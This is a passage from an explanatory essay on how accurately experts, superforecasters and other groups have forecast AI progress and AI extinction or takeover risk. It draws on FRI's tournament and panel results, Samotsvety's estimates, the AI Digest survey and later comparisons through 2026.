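Both groups' numbers may also be unreliable because people are bad at telling small probabilities apart. FRI asked several hundred members of the public for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. When it showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

The lower figure may still be wrong. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it, and they may have meant only that the risk was very low. FRI had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts when Karger gave the interview, so nobody knew how much their answers would change.

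This weakens confidence in both medians, but I would be a poor explanation of the distance between them.

Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% and superforecasters put it at 2.1%, although the two groups gave almost the same tiny figure for natural extinction.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

As a substitute for scoring forecasts about 2100, FRI measured intersubjective accuracy, or skill at predicting other people's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the method. Organisers put strong forecasters in separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median. If each team expects the other to study the question seriously, its best strategy is to look for the right answer, since a serious team should end up near it. The method fails if teams collude or settle on an easy guess, and Karger,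 Atanasov and Tetlock call such scores imperfect proxies for real accuracy.

In the XPT, people who scored well on this measure gave lower risk estimates. The top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters.

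Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were equally good at predicting experts. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so an expert with a low estimate could have predicted the superforecasters well without knowing anything special about AI. These results therefore don't establish that the better judges were less worried.

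Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. These participants also gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people look for confirming evidence when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. They may be right, but someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after it passes some threshold would show the same pattern.

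### Another group with a strong record

Samotsvety, the group of competitive forecasters that Yagudin co-leads, also chose its members mainly for their past accuracy, and a few of them are superforecasters. In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, Samotsvety (2022) published a forecast of a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would take over by 2100. The forecast combined estimates from 11 members, ranging from 3% to 91.5%.

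Samotsvety's takeover forecast is not directly comparable with the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, because a takeover need not kill everyone. A commenter on Rosenberg and colleagues' post guessed that extinction is perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Under that guess, Samotsvety's forecast implies about a 5% chance of extinction, still 13 times the superforecasters' figure.

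Another pair of questions matches more closely. Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. XPT superforecasters, using a similar definition of AGI, gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Existential catastrophe is again the broader outcome, but the gap between the two forecasts is large.

Samotsvety's ties to effective altruism may explain part of the difference. Among the five members who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining, the takeover estimate was 14%, or 23% conditional on AGI. Most members had also read or skimmed a long report on the dangers of power-seeking AI, which the group had discussed over several weeks. They may have been better informed than the typical superforecaster, or more receptive to the argument. Either way, someone who decided in 2022 to trust track records would still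 have had to choose between two groups with good records and very different estimates.

### From months to decades

Superforecasters earned their records on questions about elections, wars and prices that mostly resolved within months, but in the XPT they had to forecast the next 78 years and a technology with no precedent. Karger adds that most research on forecasting methods uses questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, far from the probabilities at issue here.

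Some of the superforecasters' skill, such as distrusting vivid stories and noticing overconfidence, could well carry over to long-range questions about AI. But starting from base rates and revising in small steps works best when the future resembles the past, and the two groups disagree largely about whether AI will break that pattern. Experts may notice a break sooner. However, they have no scored record on questions about 2100 either, so doubts about the superforecasters are not a reason to trust the experts. Karger points out that the true risk could also lie outside the range between the two groups' estimates.

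On the XPT's shorter-run questions, the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried gave similar forecasts. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Even a clear win for one side would have been weak evidence about extinction risk by 2100, because people who disagreed about that risk had largely agreed about the next few years.

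## Who has forecast AI progress more accurately since 2022?

Behind the overall tie on the resolved XPT questions, experts did better on AI and superforecasters did better on climate technology. FRI published the scores in September 2025 and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved, and these also covered nuclear weapons and bioweapons. FRI compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields, which most earlier research had not done. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

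### Four surprises in AI

The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. Three outcomes are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems. The fourth is the gold-medal performance by AI systems in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
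|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Experts did better on every row, though a forecast of 8.6% for something that happens is still a bad miss.

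To see how much these results should count, imagine someone who starts with no view on which group understands AI better. By Bayes' rule, each outcome multiplies the odds in the experts' favour by the ratio in the last column. All four together give

$$2.3 \times 3.5 \times 2.2 \times 3.7 \approx 65$$

The combined ratio of 65 to 1, which would turn even odds into a 98% chance that the experts had the more accurate view, is valid only if the four outcomes were independent. They were not, because general improvements in language models raised all three benchmark scores, and a system that can win olympiad gold should be able to solve most of MATH easily. In the extreme case, the gold medal could have happened only if the other three outcomes happened too. The probability of all four would then equal the probability of the gold medal, so the ratio would be 3.7 to 1, which turns even odds into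 79%. The right ratio is probably much closer to 3.7 than to 65, because a single development, language models improving faster than expected, explains most of the results in the table.

The Brier score, which is based on squared error, is less sensitive to such differences. On a yes-or-no question about the gold medal, the experts' 8.6% would score 1.67 and the superforecasters' 2.3% would score 1.91, both close to the worst possible score of 2. Two groups can therefore get similar Brier scores even when one gave a surprising event almost four times the probability that the other did.

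*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same error in forecasts that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, and the true scores fell at the far upper end of the range they had thought possible.

### Did superforecasters simply expect less change?

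Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide straight from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

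Perhaps superforecasters expect less change from any technology, which helps them when progress stalls and hurts them when it speeds up. This fits the difference between the groups on all six outcomes. It does not explain the errors they shared, because people who expected little change would not have overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 32. Both groups misjudged which technologies were about to grow rapidly.

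Another explanation is that specialists are enthusiastic about their own subjects, and that this happened to make their forecasts more accurate in AI. If experts instead expect more change everywhere, AI experts should also have been more optimistic than superforecasters about hydrogen prices. FRI gave participants a random selection of the shorter-run questions, so its data might help to settle this. Under either explanation, the experts' lead on AI comes partly from a general leaning that made experts less accurate on climate, so it is weaker evidence of insight into AI than the ratios alone suggest.

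### Simple rules, medians and beliefs about risk

Individuals in both groups failed to beat two rules that require no judgement, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This result weakens the case for human forecasters of any kind, and it conflicts with the view of Leech and Yagudin, who had been confident that good forecasters beat simple statistical models. FRI attributes the result partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or figures that move slowly. A no-change rule would have done very badly on the four AI outcomes.

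The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. On these questions, combining forecasts therefore improved accuracy far more than choosing the right group. Still, there was only weak evidence that even the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend.

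FRI had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose views on long-run risk deserved more trust. It divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts had given lower risk estimates in 2022, but those who were good at predicting events had not. The test is imprecise because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

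The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the odds on which group forecasts better should shift nine to one towards the experts. If he doesn't, they should shift only about 1.09 to 1 towards the superforecasters, who would need many such non-events to offset one expert success.

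### How the two groups have changed their minds

The XPT forecasts date from before the release of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how either group forecasts now. In June 2025 FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress.

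Experts were still too cautious on some questions. In a wave that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. A commenter on FRI's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models before it had solved three between them. The forecast was clearly too low, but the score is a noisy measure of how far off it was, because each problem adds almost seven points.

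By spring 2026 the superforecasters had moved closer to the experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, FRI reports on a survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May and repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040. Panellists answered on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological importance, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who took part both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap from 0.36 to 0.17.

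Superforecasters now expected particular milestones slightly sooner than experts did. The last two rows below use a measure from the testing organisation METR. It is the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, where a task's difficulty is expressed as the time a human expert would need.

| Median forecast, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
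| Year AGI arrives, if it does before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not reported |
| Year AI can do eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

In the XPT in 2022, the median superforecaster's expected date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the median expert's. By 2026, the median superforecaster in LEAP expected AGI three years earlier than the median expert. The two studies used different definitions and participants, so the size of the change means little, but superforecasters no longer seem more sceptical than experts that AGI will arrive soon.

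Superforecasters succeeded in the ACE tournaments partly because they were willing to revise their forecasts. But these revisions came after years of surprises and may not have gone far enough. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could handle tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the other two medians. FRI wants to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions like these and see what else they believe. Until it publishes accuracy scores, LEAP is better evidence of how opinions have changed than of who forecasts AI best.

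### Enthusiasts who forecast 2025

Followers of the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, did rather well at forecasting that progress over a single year. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest invited them to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the 421 responses with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
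|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

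Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Respondents chose to join the panel and were not selected for their credentials or past forecasting scores.

The respondents, who might be expected to overestimate progress, did so on SWE-bench Verified and also overestimated how much the public would worry, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion would still have produced only $19 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which the respondents had given just a 30% chance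 of happening.

Superforecasters did not answer as a group, so the good benchmark forecasts do not prove that enthusiasts beat them. A one-year forecast is also easier than the three-year forecasts in the XPT, and respondents could use the news that OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Similarly, short-run accuracy in the XPT had no clear connection with beliefs about long-run risk.

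Two individual results slightly support Leech and Yagudin's advice to look for good forecasters among people who know the subject. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th.

### Todd's comparison

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes the widest comparison of groups, checking 18 months of forecasts against events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

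Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it had reached $100 billion in July. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and, despite being more bullish than most of the panel, forecast a FrontierMath score of only 32% for the end of 2026. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Months before Todd made his forecast, the AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, so a much better estimate was available.

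Todd blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts often fell between the new trend and the old one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When a score is low and progress is steady, it tends to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, and someone who expects another two points each time will quickly fall behind. If most forecasters made the first mistake, the long list of underestimates is largely one error repeated, as the four XPT surprises were.

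Todd chose which forecasts to compare and was one of the forecasters, which is a reason to be careful with the ranking, although he openly reports his own misses. Timing is a bigger problem, because a comparison made before all the forecasts can be checked will find too many underestimates of progress and so favor whichever group expected the fastest progress. Suppose forecasters expect two milestones in 2030, but one arrives in 2026 and the other will arrive in 2034. In 2026 people can see that the first forecast was too late, but not yet that the second was too early.

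Questions whose dates have passed avoid this problem, and some of the results support Todd. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Fast benchmark progress therefore does not show that every forecast about AI has been too cautious.

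### Mathematics and the AI researchers

Experts' forecasts failed most clearly in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated in a survey when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, about 28 years sooner, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

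Experts in LEAP were less far off. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Helping is easier than solving, so the two answers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that forecasts depend heavily on which experts one asks. Todd, who follows AI closely, gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw such progress, in a July 2025 prediction that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed as fantasy. When enough people make predictions, someone will usually be right, so this success is weak evidence that Schmidt's next forecast deserves more weight than anyone else's.

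### AI systems with track records

AI systems can now be selected by track record too. FRI runs ForecastBench, which scores them against superforecasters, and in July 2026 it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question that summer. The gap was far from statistically significant, and was down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, but professionals still took the top four individual places in summer 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench relies on superforecasts from 2024, made by people who worked largely alone and revised little. It also thinks many of the questions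 are unlike those decision-makers ask, and suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they see, since one earlier model's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. FRI concedes that its comparison grows less reliable as the human forecasts age. A good general record has not yet made these systems reliable at forecasting AI progress. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.
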